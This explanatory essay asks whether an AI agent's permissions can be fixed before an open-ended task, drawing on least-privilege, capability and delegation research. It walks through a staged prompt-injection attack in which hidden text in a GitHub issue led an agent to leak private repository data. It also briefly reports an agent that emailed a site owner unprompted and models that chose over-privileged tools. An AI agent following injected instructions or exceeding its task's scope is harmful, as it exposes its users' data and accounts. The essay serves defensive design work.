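# Can the authority an AI agent needs be specified before an open-ended task begins?

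## What authority an agent holds, and when it can be set

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools, which are ordinary software for tasks such as running commands on a computer, searching a mailbox or sending an email. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, applies the term to any system that combines a language model with other components to call and execute external tools. Since an agent acts on files and accounts, somebody has to decide which ones it may use and how. Under least privilege, a computer security rule dating from the 1970s, a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. This rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program because people often give an agent an open-ended goal, and the agent finds out only during the work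 which files, accounts and services the goal involves.

### Tools, credentials and authority

A language model by itself produces only text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and supplying the details the tool needs, such as the project to read. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then chooses its next request. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, call the component that makes these choices the planner. Many agents find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server.

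A tool call works only if the service receiving it accepts it. Each service has its own access control, designed for people and conventional software, and requires a credential (a password, key or token) that shows on whose behalf the request is made. Either the user delegates a credential so that the agent can act in the user's name, or an organisation gives the agent its own managed identity. Parkinson and colleagues point out that in both arrangements the issuer fixes the authority when it issues the credential, and this information is not available to the model planning the task. The model therefore selects tools without information about how much authority each choice uses.

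Their running example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where developers store software projects in repositories, through GitHub's own MCP server, using a "classic" personal access token supplied by the user. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token grants its owner's permissions, limited by the scopes (broad categories of permission) attached to it. When GitHub (2022) introduced a narrower kind of token, it explained that a classic token reaches every repository the user can access and may stay valid forever, and that its "repo" scope opens all the data in private repositories. With that scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write data.

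The user then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests that people file against a project) in one repository. This takes two read-only tools on that repository. Parkinson and colleagues later work through a configuration in which the user has 50 repositories. With 40 tools, that makes as many as 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, though somewhat fewer in practice because some tools do not concern a repository. The summary needs two of these combinations. The rest is over-grant, meaning permissions that the agent has but the task does not need.

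The user could have issued one of the newer fine-grained tokens, with read access to that repository and nothing else. But the next task is to fix a failing build (the automated process that compiles and tests the code), which requires write access. The task after that may involve a different repository. The token that fitted the first task exactly is now an under-grant, meaning that the assistant lacks a permission it needs.

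A permission allows an agent to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. Authority is everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control theory, with two users of one computer. Alice has permission to read the system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although no rule gives him permission. Alan Karp gave a shorter example on a mailing list for capability researchers (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). Someone who may call a service that updates a database in response has permission to make the call and authority to change the database.

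A program's authority is harder to determine than its permissions. Anyone can look up its permissions in the rules, but its authority also depends on how every program it can talk to will behave. Miller and Shapiro observe that nobody can in general predict whether Bob will eventually gain permission to read the file; an analysis of the rules alone can show either that he never will or only that he might.

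GitHub's MCP server shows how an agent can have more authority than its listed tools provide. The server's settings let an owner enable individual tools or groups of tools, or restrict the whole server to reading (GitHub, 2025). Since January 2026, the server has also checked the scopes of classic tokens and hidden tools that the token cannot operate (GitHub, 2026). Both features limit the tools available to the model, but not what the token permits. An agent that also had a command line and found the token in a configuration file could use it without going through the server. Scopes also distinguish kinds of operation, not repositories, so hiding tools by scope does not restrict access to the other 49 repositories. Parkinson and colleagues therefore define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause on every resource, including through any credential or tool server it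 can reach. They concede that accounting for all of this authority soundly is an open research problem.

### Least privilege, access control lists and capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is one of eight design principles in a passage that security courses still teach from; Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page for his students in *Principles*. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons were mainly practical. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege.

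That sentence assumes somebody can state what the job needs, which is reasonable for a compiler but doubtful for an agent told to "sort out my release". The word "privileges" is also ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro think it unclear whether the principle requires the least permission or the least authority, and they regard the difference as enormous. If an agent has only two permissions, and one lets it call a tool server that holds a powerful token, it meets the requirement for least permission but may have far more authority than the job needs.

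Practice fell short of the principle long before agents, because people gave much simpler software more permissions than it needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. The first figure probably overstates the excess, since a permission that went unused during the measurement period may still be needed later.

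An access control list, one of the two classic ways of recording who may do what in a system, belongs to the resource. It names the principals (the people or other accountable entities) who may have access. When a request arrives, the system identifies the principal making it and checks the list. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's essay on agents, gives the example of a word processor saving a document. The operating system checks whether the user may write to that file, but not whether the user wanted the file saved, so the word processor can do anything to the user's files that the user could do. An agent that acts under a user's identity likewise passes the check for every resource whose list names the user.

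A capability belongs to the party that uses it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object the ticket names. The ticket both identifies a resource and permits its use. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as plain text and must open the files itself, so it has to run with the user's power to open any file the user might have named. With "cat", in the form they show, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes along two open connections, which are all the authority the copying requires. On present systems "cat" still runs with the user's full power, though it doesn't need it. GitHub's classic token resembles a ticket because GitHub accepts it from whoever presents it, but it doesn't single out a repository. In effect, it is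 closer to a portable form of the user's identity.

### Why unused permissions matter

An unused permission is risky mainly because an agent doesn't always do what its user meant. It can make mistakes, the danger Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, and it is open to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads can make it serve someone else's purpose. Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and the web page or email the agent fetches both reach the model as text. Michael and Roesner describe the resulting confusion of instructions with data as unavoidable in agents. Most of the systems in their survey that state a threat model guard against an agent that isn't malicious but goes wrong because of injected text or its own errors.

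Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents an attack on a set-up like the one in the running example. Anyone may file an issue on a public repository. The company's researchers filed one containing hidden instructions on a public repository of their own, then played the user and made a harmless request to look at the open issues. The agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Claude Desktop, read the issue and followed the instructions. It fetched data from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where the attacker could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, an independent news report, noted that the attack exploited no bug in the server, which had access to the private data because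 it worked through the user's account.

This was a staged demonstration by a firm that sells a defence against such attacks, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it happens. The attack also depended on the user's settings. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs wrote, without giving a count, that many users choose "Always Allow". The case does establish that the attack used permissions the task did not need. The injected instruction required reading private repositories and opening a pull request, and summarising issues requires neither. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a token limited to read access to the one public repository would have prevented the attack.

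### Three moments for setting authority

An owner can set an agent's authority at deployment, when installing the agent and connecting it to its services. This is when the owner creates the GitHub token and chooses which of the MCP server's tools to switch on. At this point the owner knows roughly what the agent is for, but not which tasks it will get.

Authority can also be set at the start of a task, when someone has written the request down and a person, a policy or a model can try to work out what it will require. Semgrep proposes a protocol in which an agent must ask for capabilities "scoped to the task, not the session". Before summarising quarterly reports, for instance, the agent requests permission to list and read files in that quarter's folder, with an expiry time. If one of the reports contains an injected order to delete all files, the attempt fails because the agent has no capability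 to delete anything. Five of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed predict a policy from context, such as the wording of the user's request, to try to spare the user from specifying one.

The last option is to decide during the task, when the agent is about to take a particular step. A person may approve or reject a single action through a permission prompt. The agent may also make an escalation request, asking for a permission it does not yet hold, and a person, a fixed rule or another model can decide whether to grant it. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's chat mode in mid-2026, it required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to give that approval in advance.

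Whoever decides on access when the agent needs it knows the most about the action, including the exact file and operation. But by then the agent may have read hostile text, and an attacker may have prompted the request. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the explanation shown to an owner to be based on facts from the trusted component that issues credentials, not on the agent's own account. A grant made before the agent reads any outside content avoids this risk, though it may be less precise.

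To set authority "in advance" can mean acting at deployment or at the start of a task, since both come before the work. It can also mean two different things as to what gets set. An owner may fix the exact set of permissions that the agent will hold until it finishes. Or the owner may fix only an outer limit, called an envelope, within which the agent's permissions can grow as the task unfolds. Parkinson and colleagues write the baseline that an agent holds at rest as *B*, the envelope as *V*, and the authority held at time *t* as *H*<sub>t</sub>, and they require that

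*B* ⊆ *H*<sub>t</sub> ⊆ *V*

at every moment: the agent always has its baseline and never goes beyond the envelope. Fixing an exact set in advance is the special case in which *B* and *V* coincide and nothing can move between them.

If an exact set is too wide, the agent holds the surplus permissions from the start, and so does anyone who manages to inject an instruction. An envelope that is too wide carries less immediate risk because the agent still has to request each extra permission from something that can refuse. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, this is an issuer that grants temporary leases against a budget. Their illustrative configuration has a baseline that covers reading issues on two public repositories, and an envelope that allows reading and writing the contents of all 50 repositories and opening pull requests. An owner can write both down before knowing of any task. The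 build fix falls outside the baseline but inside the envelope, so it can go ahead without a policy change. However, an envelope that wide doesn't determine which of the 50 repositories the assistant should be able to write to at a given time, so a person or system still has to decide that during the work.

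## The argument that open-ended tasks defeat advance grants

Nobody knew at the start of the build fix where the fault lay, so nobody could say which repository the assistant would have to change. Critics of least privilege for agents generalize from cases like this. They argue that the resources a task needs depend on what the agent finds while doing it, which nobody knows at the start, so any permissions an owner sets beforehand will turn out too wide or too narrow. They expect that builders will grant far more than any one task needs, that agents with less will keep interrupting their users with permission prompts, and that users who tire of the prompts will switch the checks off. Different authors argue for different parts of this account, and the last part, that users will switch the checks off, has the least support.

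### Variation between tasks and within a task

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, begin with the fact that an agent needs different permissions for different tasks. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list its permissions at installation and an outsider can check the list against the code. A general-purpose agent has no fixed program to check, only a user's request. Their example is a browser agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for hosting code. It needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs access to the comment box.

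*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that writes and enforces policies for agents, presents the same fact as a dilemma. An agent asked to refund whoever sent the user money last week must be able to make payments. An agent asked to summarise the inbox doesn't need that ability, and if it has it, an instruction hidden in an email may lead it to steal. A single policy covering both tasks must either allow payments or forbid them, so it will be wrong for one of the tasks.

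But this argument works only against grants fixed at deployment. An owner who waits until the user has typed the request can allow payments if it asks for a refund and forbid them if it asks for a summary. Tiffany and colleagues do this by having a model write a separate policy for each request before the agent starts.

An argument against granting authority at the start of a task has to show that the authority needed can vary within the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that the agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, and that the agent may discover a resource or pick a different tool only after examining intermediate results. Tiffany and colleagues give the clearest example, in which a user tells an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list at a given web address. The agent must first fetch the page, but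 after that any tool might be appropriate. A list of permissions fixed before the fetch would therefore have to include everything to allow every legitimate version of the task.

The same paper reports the opposite error. One task in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, was to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. A model had chosen the allowed tools from the user's request alone, and it left out sending email because the user had not asked for it. The to-do list required a reply, so the task failed.

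### The objection stated with sets

Let *o* stand for everything the agent observes during a task, *N*(*o*) for the permissions the task needs given those observations, and *G* for the fixed grant. The over-grant, *G* ∖ *N*(*o*), is the set of permissions granted but not needed. The under-grant, *N*(*o*) ∖ *G*, is the set needed but not granted. Both are empty only when *G* = *N*(*o*).

Suppose that *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub> are both possible and require different permissions. *G* cannot equal both *N*(*o*<sub>1</sub>) and *N*(*o*<sub>2</sub>), so it is wrong in at least one case. An owner can therefore avoid both errors in every case only if *N* is the same whatever the agent observes, in which case the owner can grant those permissions.

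In an invented version of the build fix, the agent needs read access to an application and a shared library (*r*) to find the fault. It then needs write access to either the application (*a*) or the library (*b*), depending on where the fault is. To be sure the agent has enough access, the owner must grant {*r*, *a*, *b*}, which always includes one permission the task doesn't need. If the owner instead wants to be sure of granting nothing unnecessary, they can grant only {*r*}, and the agent will always have to ask for one more permission.

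The result is correct but weak, since it doesn't measure how large the error is. A grant with one unneeded permission fails the test just as GitHub's classic token does.

It also depends on how finely the owner divides permissions. Whatever the transaction history contains, the refund needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. If each permission covers a whole tool, *N* is constant and the owner can grant it exactly. But Tiffany and colleagues point out that this grant would let the agent send any sum to anyone. If each permission covers one recipient and one amount, *N* depends on a history the agent hasn't read yet. Coarse permissions make a task's needs easier to predict, but each one allows more than the task needs.

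The word "needs" is slippery as well. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. One plan processes the records locally. Another retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, although the task can do without the extra ones. They therefore want the agent to look for a plan π that meets the user's standard of quality and satisfies

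*A*(π) ⊆ *G*,

where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires. On this view a grant is too narrow only when no adequate plan fits inside it, and counting the permissions missing from the agent's first plan overstates the shortfall.

Agents may not often look for a plan that needs less authority unless prompted. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more privileged tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Looking for another route can also cause harm. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

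A user might also refuse a permission that the task needs. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, counts an action as over-privileged if the task does not need it or if it exceeds the authority given in the user's prompt. By that standard, knowing *N*(*o*) exactly would not be enough to decide what to grant.

### How small gaps add up over a long task

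The longer a task is, the more likely it is to need something the grant does not list. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 20 steps and each step has a 5% chance of needing an unlisted resource. The expected number of requests is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without an interruption is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. For a task of 200 steps, the expected number of requests is 10, and the chance of no interruption falls to about 0.004%. To get back to roughly 36% over 200 steps, the owner would have to cut the chance of needing an unlisted resource at each step to about 0.5%, a tenth of the original rate.

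Independence is doing much of the work here. Suppose instead that half of all tasks never need anything unlisted and the other half need something at 10% of their steps. The average is still 5%, but the picture changes:

| Steps (all numbers invented) | Expected requests | No interruption, gaps independent | No interruption, gaps concentrated in half the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 56% |
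| 200 | 10 | 0.004% | 50% |

Real needs probably cluster. An agent that discovers a second repository will need to read its code, then its build log, and then perhaps to write to it. Zhou and Zhang note that several tool calls may carry out a single decision the user has approved, so one approval can cover them all. That would reduce the number of approval requests as well as the number of interrupted tasks. However, later steps may stray further from anything the user's original request mentioned, and the chance of a gap in the grant would then rise as the work goes on.

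Tiffany and colleagues compared unrestricted agents with agents limited to a list of tools drawn up from the prompt. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, most of which take at most five turns, the restricted agents completed zero to two fewer tasks, depending on the model. If each step had a 5% chance of needing a tool missing from the list, more than a fifth of five-step tasks would have needed one. On a sample of 20 tasks from Toolathlon, where tasks take dozens of turns and draw on more than 600 tools, the restricted agents generally did worse than the unrestricted ones. This is consistent with longer tasks being more likely to need a missing tool, though 20 tasks is a small sample.

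These lists named only tools and did not limit which files or recipients the agent could use them on, so they avoided some under-grant but caused over-grant. The researchers wrote 212 attacks for the long tasks and assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent. The fixed lists ruled out 32.4% of the attacks. This low figure is unsurprising because each attack deliberately targeted tools that its task needed.

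### The three predicted outcomes

Builders who want their agents to finish the job can grant everything the job might need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that the flexible execution that makes agents valuable "tempts developers to expose broad tool inventories and credentials at initialization". Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes companies that give an agent every credential an employee in that role might ever use. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that one permission set sufficient for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any particular task requires. So far, the prediction follows from the set argument, assuming only that builders care about finished tasks.

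An owner who grants an agent less authority will face requests for more. Parkinson and colleagues write that granting narrow authority and requiring approval for each extension shifts the burden to users. That holds if a person answers the requests, but a person doesn't have to. Tiffany and colleagues' system returns a refused call to the agent with the reason, and the agent tries again. In mid-2026, however, Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents they examined asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time, and they describe the prompts as frequent.

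The claim that users will then disable the checks is about how people behave, so reasoning about sets cannot establish it. Parkinson and colleagues make a milder prediction, that users are likely to approve broad increases in authority so they can get on with the work, and cite one vendor's report that users approved 93% of prompts. Michael and Roesner, drawing on older research, say that users often over-grant when prompts overwhelm them. In both accounts, users leave the check running but stop exercising judgement. Invariant Labs' remark about "Always Allow", which gives no figures, is closer to the claim that users disable the checks.

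The prediction also depends on the product and the user. Someone can disable a check only if the software allows it, and ChatGPT's chat mode apparently did not. A user with a production database at stake may tolerate more questions than one sorting holiday photographs. A high approval rate is also ambiguous evidence for the prediction, because a user whose agent asks only for sensible things should approve nearly all of them.

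### An exact set and an outer limit

The set argument rules out a grant that equals *N*(*o*) in every case. An envelope only has to contain *N*(*o*) in nearly all cases and exclude enough authority to be worth having, which is an easier condition to meet.

In the invented build fix, {*r*, *a*, *b*} works as an envelope, though not as an exact grant. The owner can write it down before anyone knows where the fault is, the task never needs anything beyond it, and it excludes the other 48 repositories and the power to delete the remaining two. An owner can also set a limit without predicting what the task will need, by listing what the agent must never do.

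Not everything an agent learns during the work requires a wider grant. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a summary to the company's contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a document the agent retrieves contains a request to copy in Bob as well. The agent learns both things after the task has started, but the directory only fills in a detail of a permission the user has already given, whereas copying in Bob would require a new one. Similarly, in the refund case, the owner can decide before the agent has seen any transactions that it may pay only someone who sent money in the past week, and only an amount that appears in those records. This rule refers to what the agent will find, so variation in *N* is not a problem as long as the owner can say in advance how it varies.

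This reply has two limits. For the to-do list on a web page, the smallest envelope that never blocks the agent's work contains every tool the agent has, and so excludes nothing. An envelope also limits the damage a careless "yes" can do, but doesn't by itself reduce the number of requests. If a person has to answer each one, the 200-step task still produces ten, and the second and third predictions still hold.

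### Which tasks are open-ended

For many tasks that people call open-ended, the authority needed can be specified before the task begins. A single request to a coding assistant, such as "comment on issue 745", may name everything the assistant needs, even though the hundreds of different requests it handles in a month look impossible to specify together. When the user names a resource, doing so can also grant permission to use it, and the object-capability reply starts from this point.

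Other requests are vague. Tiffany and colleagues give the examples of "handle my inbox" and of "reply to Bob" when two people called Bob have written. The agent can't find out what the user wants by reading more email, but it might by asking the user before the task starts. This interrupts the user once, before the agent has read anything hostile.

The extra resources an agent seeks are sometimes optional. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent summarising a GitLab issue that sees the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both for completeness. If the user would have been content with the first summary, the agent did not need the second issue to complete the task. How good a result the user expects therefore determines whether *N* depends on the observations.

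Debugging, investigating an incident and following instructions that someone else has written are fully open-ended, because the agent has to discover facts that determine which resources matter. But they may not stay open-ended throughout. Zhou and Zhang observe that gathering enough information to choose a plan may take less access than carrying it out, and they suggest authorising limited exploration first and requesting any further access afterwards. This suits the to-do list, because the remaining tasks may be quite specific once the agent has fetched the page. It suits a build failure less well, since a developer often learns whether a repair works only by making it, and has to look elsewhere if it fails.

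### Computing permissions from the text of the task

Noyan takes the opposing view, that agents make least privilege easier. Companies settled for permissions based on an employee's role because changing a person's access for every task would have taken too much time and coordination. An agent's task, unlike an employee's job, arrives as machine-readable text. A small model can compute the permissions from that text when someone assigns the work, and Noyan expects the decision to take milliseconds. Noyan argues that an agent is more governable than an employee in this one respect. Noyan had already argued in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that this approach improves security because an agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist in its context, however clever its reasoning.

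This is a good answer to the argument from variation between tasks, and it removes most of the excuse for giving an agent everything its role might require. It is a weaker answer to variation within a task, because a request may refer to a resource without identifying it, as "the person who sent me money last week" does, or may point to a page that nobody has read yet. Noyan acknowledges that the design is still limited on tasks whose scope grows over several steps. Even on synthetic company tasks described in a prompt, the recommended version of the classifier withheld a needed permission about a fifth of the time.

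A model could recompute the permissions each time the agent discovers something. But the new information often comes from outside, and text that shows a genuine need may also contain an injected instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and predicting a new policy whenever the task changes. They judge this secure, but the agent loses what it has learned, and on a debugging task, what it learned is why it needs the new permission.

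## The object-capability reply: authority passed along with the thing it concerns

Researchers in the object-capability tradition, who build software from parts that can affect one another only through references they hold, accept most of this objection, having already made it about ordinary programs. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) argue in *The Structure of Authority* that an owner can't list the permissions a program will need in a policy file beforehand, because its needs change as it runs. They also reject adding permissions one at a time, because users would face "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes".

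They conclude that least authority never required a list of permissions written in advance. Nobody can tell how much authority is adequate until someone makes a request, but a request normally identifies the thing it concerns, so whoever makes the request can pass along the permission with it.

Their example is a game of Solitaire, which has to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and save the score in one file. Nobody can know at installation which file that will be, because the player chooses it. A conventional system can run the game with all the player's authority, or isolate it so thoroughly that it can't save a score. If choosing the file also gives the game permission to write to it, the system doesn't have to do either.

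Miller and colleagues borrow part of the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner has the knowledge needed to coordinate everyone's plans. To allocate least authority across a whole system, an administrator would have to understand the duties of every component, whereas a component making a request needs information only about that request.

### How a reference carries permission

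The least authority a program needs depends partly on how others tell it what to work on. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), makes this point by contrasting "cp", which receives file names as text, with "cat", which receives files already open. A tool server that takes a repository's name as text is like "cp", so it holds a token for every repository the user might mention.

In an object-capability system, every part of a program passes references in the way that the shell passes open files to "cat". Suppose that object A holds references to objects B and C. It can send B a message containing the reference to C, and from then on B can use C. Miller and colleagues list the other ways in which B could come to hold that reference: B created C, or A supplied the reference when creating B, or B held it when the system started. If *R*<sub>t</sub>(X) is the set of references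 that X holds at time *t*, then A can introduce B to C only when

*b* ∈ *R*<sub>t</sub>(A) and *c* ∈ *R*<sub>t</sub>(A),

where *b* and *c* are references to B and C. Afterwards *c* belongs to B's set too. B's permissions can therefore grow during the work without anyone having listed them, but only through something that already has the reference.

Joining the name to the permission also prevents the confused deputy error, in which a program uses its own permissions on a resource that someone else named. Semgrep retells the original case, from 1977. A compiler at Tymshare, an early company that rented out computing time, could write to a system directory because it kept statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change it named it as the output file, and the compiler used its own permission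 to overwrite it. If users had had to pass a reference to the output file, no user could have passed one for the billing file.

The attack that Invariant Labs staged through GitHub's tool server has a similar structure. A hostile issue can contain the name of a private repository but not permission to read it, so the instruction in it worked only because the agent's token also covered the private repositories. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues warn about this problem in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation. When one delegation covers several resources, the holder must say separately which one it means, which brings back the confused deputy problem.

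### The powerbox

People who use a computer by clicking don't pass references in messages, but they do select files. The powerbox turns that selection into a grant. NowhereMan (2006), in *The Powerbox*, a short wiki note, describes it as the ordinary dialog for opening or saving a file, with the added job of giving the program the matching capability. It works as follows:

1. A program starts with a small fixed set of permissions for its own code and libraries, and none for the user's documents.
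2. The user clicks "Open", and a file chooser appears. It belongs to the powerbox, a separate trusted process that can reach all the user's files.
3. The user selects a file.
4. The powerbox gives the program access to that file and no other.

The user would have chosen the file anyway, so the grant takes no extra effort and no question about security appears.

CapDesk demonstrated this idea in a working desktop, where an application received a reference to a file when the user double-clicked it, picked it in a dialog or dragged it onto a window. Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, did something similar for existing Windows programs. It ran each program in a separate user account with almost no permissions. When the user opened a spreadsheet in Excel, Polaris copied it into a folder that Excel's account could reach and synchronised the copy with the original. This gave Excel authority to change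 the original file, although its account had no permission to do so, until Polaris stopped synchronising. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly left macros switched on, since a malicious macro could reach little beyond the open document.

The evidence that this worked for users is encouraging but informal. From June 2005, 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outside it used a test version of Polaris. The developers said that most hardly noticed it, and that one executive used it for several days before learning it was there. They did not report how many prompts it avoided. Some software failed under Polaris, including many games and the encryption program PGP, and Polaris did not prevent a virus from sending the open document over the network.

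Polaris also handled linked spreadsheets badly. A spreadsheet may draw figures from a second file that the user never selected and may not know about, so the powerbox has no selection to act on. This is a small version of the agent's problem, because the program discovers what else it needs by reading what it already has.

Even in these designs, the owner grants some authority in advance. Miller and colleagues expect the user of a hypothetical CapDesk email program to grant it access to the mail server once, by configuration. CapDesk needs all of the user's authority to hand out parts of it, so a flaw in CapDesk exposes all of that authority. Miller notes that two reviewers found many vulnerabilities in the web browser built to demonstrate the approach.

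In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) extended the idea beyond files to resources such as a phone's camera and other applications' data. They wanted users to grant access without a disruptive prompt. They built their design into the research operating system ServiceOS. An application embeds a "gadget", a control that the system supplies and ties to a particular operation. When a user presses a camera gadget, for example, they both ask for a picture and permit the application to take it.

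The system has to supply the control because a click alone doesn't show which operation the user meant to authorise. *AWare*, a later paper on protecting sensors such as microphones, describes a simpler scheme that authorises whatever request immediately follows a user's click. A malicious application can exploit this by submitting its own request before the application the user meant to operate does. A gadget links the click to a specific operation.

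### When the agent chooses the resource

Some requests to agents fit this pattern well. If a user attaches a file and types "summarise this", the software around the model can give the agent read access to that file and nothing else. An instruction hidden in the file then couldn't make the agent open other documents.

A typed description such as "summarise the March contract" is less straightforward, because something has to work out which file the user means. A small trusted program could search the file names, and ask the user to choose if two match, before the agent reads anything from outside. If the agent searches instead, it needs to be able to read every file that might be the March contract, which is the "cp" design again.

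Now suppose a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell. The agent opens the sales figures and sees that the fall is confined to one region. It looks up returns in that region and finds that most of the returned goods came from one warehouse, so its next step is to read the warehouse's email. The manager only asked a question, and the agent chose which resources to use. Because the manager never identified the mailbox, the request could not carry the authority to read it.

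A file chooser that opens at each step at the agent's request is another form of permission prompt. It may be better than a yes-or-no question, since the manager has to find and select the mailbox, which takes more thought than clicking "Allow". But the manager may not know which mailbox would help, and that could be why they asked an agent.

The object-capability approach can still help when somebody other than the user knows what the agent will need. A colleague who writes a to-do list could include references to the documents it mentions. The agent would gain access to those documents by reading the list, so the user would not have to predict anything. An attacker who wrote such a list could pass on only references the attacker already held, which would not include the user's private files.

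Passing authority along with each item would handle many of the to-do lists that a fixed grant can't, but people would have to send references instead of the ordinary addresses they paste now. An attacker could still supply a reference to their own mailbox, and an agent that also holds private files could send those files there. The approach would not help with the sales investigation, because whoever compiled the regional figures had no reason to attach access to a warehouse's email.

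### Delegation to sub-agents

Somebody in the company does have access to the warehouse mailbox and could pass it on. In a further version of the reply, a parent agent or a trusted service holds broad authority and gives each sub-agent, meaning an agent started to do one part of the job, only what that part requires. Semgrep sketches how this might look. A parent that may list and read a folder of quarterly reports until one o'clock gives a sub-agent permission to read a single summary, expiring at half past twelve. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is what the first agent holds and *C*<sub>n</sub> is what the *n*th agent in the chain receives from it, then

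*C*<sub>n</sub> ⊆ … ⊆ *C*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *C*<sub>0</sub>.

This is useful protection. The sub-agent that reads the warehouse's email could have read access to one mailbox and no means of sending anything. Hidden instructions in a message could distort its summary, and through it might influence the parent, but they could not make the sub-agent itself email the company's accounts to a stranger.

However, *C*<sub>0</sub> has to include the warehouse mailbox before anyone knows that it matters. Delegation narrows the sub-agents' authority, but the agent at the top of the chain still holds all the authority the task might require. CapDesk also held everything, but it was a fixed program that released a file when the user selected one. A parent agent is a language model that releases a file when it judges that a sub-agent needs it, and it may base that judgement on text an attacker has influenced.

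A trusted service could decide by rule, but then somebody has to write rules that cover a need nobody foresaw. If the service refers the decision to a person, permission prompts return. Bucci and colleagues write that granting permissions dynamically without human involvement requires an automated policy manager, which "probably cannot be an LLM", and that defining its policies is a hard problem. They suggest conservative rules, with a person deciding the ambiguous cases.

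Their draft describes more fully what delegation would have to support. A holder must be able to delegate without undue delay, pass on part of a permission, and let the recipient delegate in turn. Each grant must be separately revocable, and the records must show who is responsible for it. They advise against forbidding recipients to delegate further, because a recipient who can't delegate will share a password or relay the requests, and the audit trail then no longer shows who did what. They expect agents to be especially prone to such workarounds.

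They also worry that a cleverly worded prompt might get an agent, in particular, to reveal a secret. Across a network, a capability usually depends on a secret, such as a token or a signing key. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, proposes an "Agent Policy Enforcer", an ordinary program without a language model that keeps the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through this program, which can block dangerous requests.

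The draft reports no experiment, and the enforcer is one of the prototypes it lists for someone to build. Its authors also accept much of the objection, including the prediction that a user who tires of answering requests will end up granting the agent a great deal of authority, though they give no data on how often this happens. Even advocates of capabilities, then, expect the same outcome as the critics when a person has to answer every request.

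### Capabilities in the agent's own code

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind, TACIT, which they describe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). An agent using TACIT writes short programs in Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To read files, the program names a directory and supplies the code that will use it. The access lasts only while that code runs. Each value's type records which capabilities the value can use, so the compiler can reject a program that tries to keep the access for later. Access to named websites and commands works similarly.

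This arrangement suits needs that emerge late. An agent that learns of a second directory on its seventh turn can name it in the program it writes on that turn, and any access it obtained earlier has already expired. But because the agent names the directory, the grant no longer reflects the user's choice. The outer limit is the environment, the set of resources and functions available to the agent's programs, which people review before the agent starts.

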